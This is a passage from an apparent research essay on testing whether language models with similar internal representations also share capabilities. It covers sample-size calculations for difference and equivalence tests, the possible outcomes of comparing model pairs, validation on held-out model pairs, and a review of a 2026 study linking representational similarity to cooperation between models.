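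Exchanges between the two models then test whether the information has the same role in both. As with stitching, the exchanges have to work in both directions, and researchers should score them on examples not used in the fitting. Signatures of particular algorithms, like those that distinguished the two ways of tracking shuffles, can add evidence about whether the models use the same procedure.

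Researchers should try the whole procedure on pairs of models where they know the answer before using it on pairs where they don't. Two models that differ only in their training seed should usually be similar in both representation and capability. A capable model and a copy with a randomised last layer should match in representation but not in capability. If the procedure gets such cases wrong, researchers have little reason to trust its result for a Transformer and a state-space model.

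### How many items the test needs

Suppose one model's true accuracy is 90% and another's is 80%. With the usual 5% two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent items per model is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.9\times0.1+0.8\times0.2)}{0.10^2}\approx196$$

or about 200. With only 50 items each, the test would miss this ten-point difference about 70% of the time.

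Failing to find a difference between two models is not evidence that they have converged. Suppose one model gets 45 of 50 items right and another gets 42. The difference isn't statistically significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −7 to +19 percentage points, so the models could be equally good or one could be far better.

Evidence of convergence requires an equivalence test. Researchers choose the largest difference they would treat as unimportant, then test whether the data rule out anything larger in either direction. If two models both have a true accuracy of 90% and the limit is 5 points, the number of items per model is

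$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times2\times0.9\times0.1}{0.05^2}\approx617$$

or about 620, three times as many as for detecting the ten-point gap. If the true accuracies are 90% and 88%, the test needs about 1,340, because the real difference is closer to the limit.

Showing that whole curves match requires the models to pass at every difficulty. If two equal models have an 80% chance of passing at each of five difficulties, they would pass all five only about a third of the time. Raising the chance of passing all five to 80% takes about 970 items per model at each difficulty, even if accuracy stays at 90% across difficulties.

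Giving both models the same items can reduce the number of items needed. If two models were each 90% accurate and their errors were independent, exactly one would be right on 18% of items. If that happened on only 10% of items, because the models tend to fail on the same ones, about 340 items would be enough instead of 620. But 100 questions about one document aren't 100 independent items, since a model that misreads the document may get many of them wrong.

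### The four possible outcomes

If both comparisons give a clear answer, a pair of models falls into one of four groups.

| Representations | Capability curves | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The pair fits the implication, but shared training data or similar size could explain both similarities |
| Similar | Different | Similarity by this measure doesn't guarantee equal capability, and the cause may lie in the readout, the memory or a detail the measure missed |
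| Different | Similar | The capability doesn't depend on one particular representation, at least as the measure defines it |
| Different | Different | The pair fits the implication, but also fits the view that representation and capability are unrelated |

Many pairs will fall into none of these groups, because their capabilities are neither clearly different nor shown to be equivalent. Counting them as similar would make convergence look more common than it is.

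One pair of systems can refute the claim that similar representations always come with similar capabilities, but testing for a statistical link requires comparing rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of 100 pairs have similar representations and that 30 of those 40 also have similar curves. If 45 of the other 60 pairs have similar curves too, the rate is 75% in both groups, and similar representations don't help predict similar capabilities. If only 15 of the 60 do, similar representations are informative, and the next step would be to check whether size or training data explains the link.

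### A result that would support the implication

A link between shared representations and shared capabilities would have strong support if similarity on task-relevant inputs predicted the difference between capability curves for unseen pairs of models better than size, training data and average benchmark score do. Researchers could measure the difference as the ratio between the input lengths at which each model's accuracy falls to 50%, which is ten in the state-tracking example. They would also need to check that adding similarity to the other three predictors reduces the prediction error.

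The unseen pairs must consist of models that were not used to fit the prediction. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If researchers set aside five models, they can fit the prediction on the 105 pairs among the other 15 and test it on the ten pairs among the five. They should leave out the 75 mixed pairs because the fit already reflects the strengths of one model in each. Ten pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, so they would have to repeat the test, setting aside different models each time. Setting aside every model with a given architecture would be a harder test.

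The closest precedent is *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026), which tested all 276 pairings of 23 language models, including each model with itself, on four cooperative games and four creative tasks. Similarity was measured by CKA on ordinary text. In one game, a model gives a one-word hint and its partner guesses the secret word. Predicted correct guesses were about 66% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar. On the creative tasks, more similar pairs produced less varied responses of about the same quality.

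Similarity remained the strongest predictor of cooperation when Potter and colleagues controlled for size difference, model family, shared tokenizer and whether the two models were identical. The main results also held in a separate analysis that controlled for the gap in MMLU scores. This is good evidence that similarity can help predict behaviour even after accounting for size or a benchmark score.

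The link between representational similarity and cooperation is weaker evidence about shared capability, because two models may cooperate well simply by associating the same words. Similarity in the early layers was most strongly linked to cooperation, which fits this explanation. Potter and colleagues also did not directly measure overlap in training data, and they suggest that similarity may partly be a proxy for it. They did not measure how performance changes with difficulty or test their predictions on models left out of the regression.
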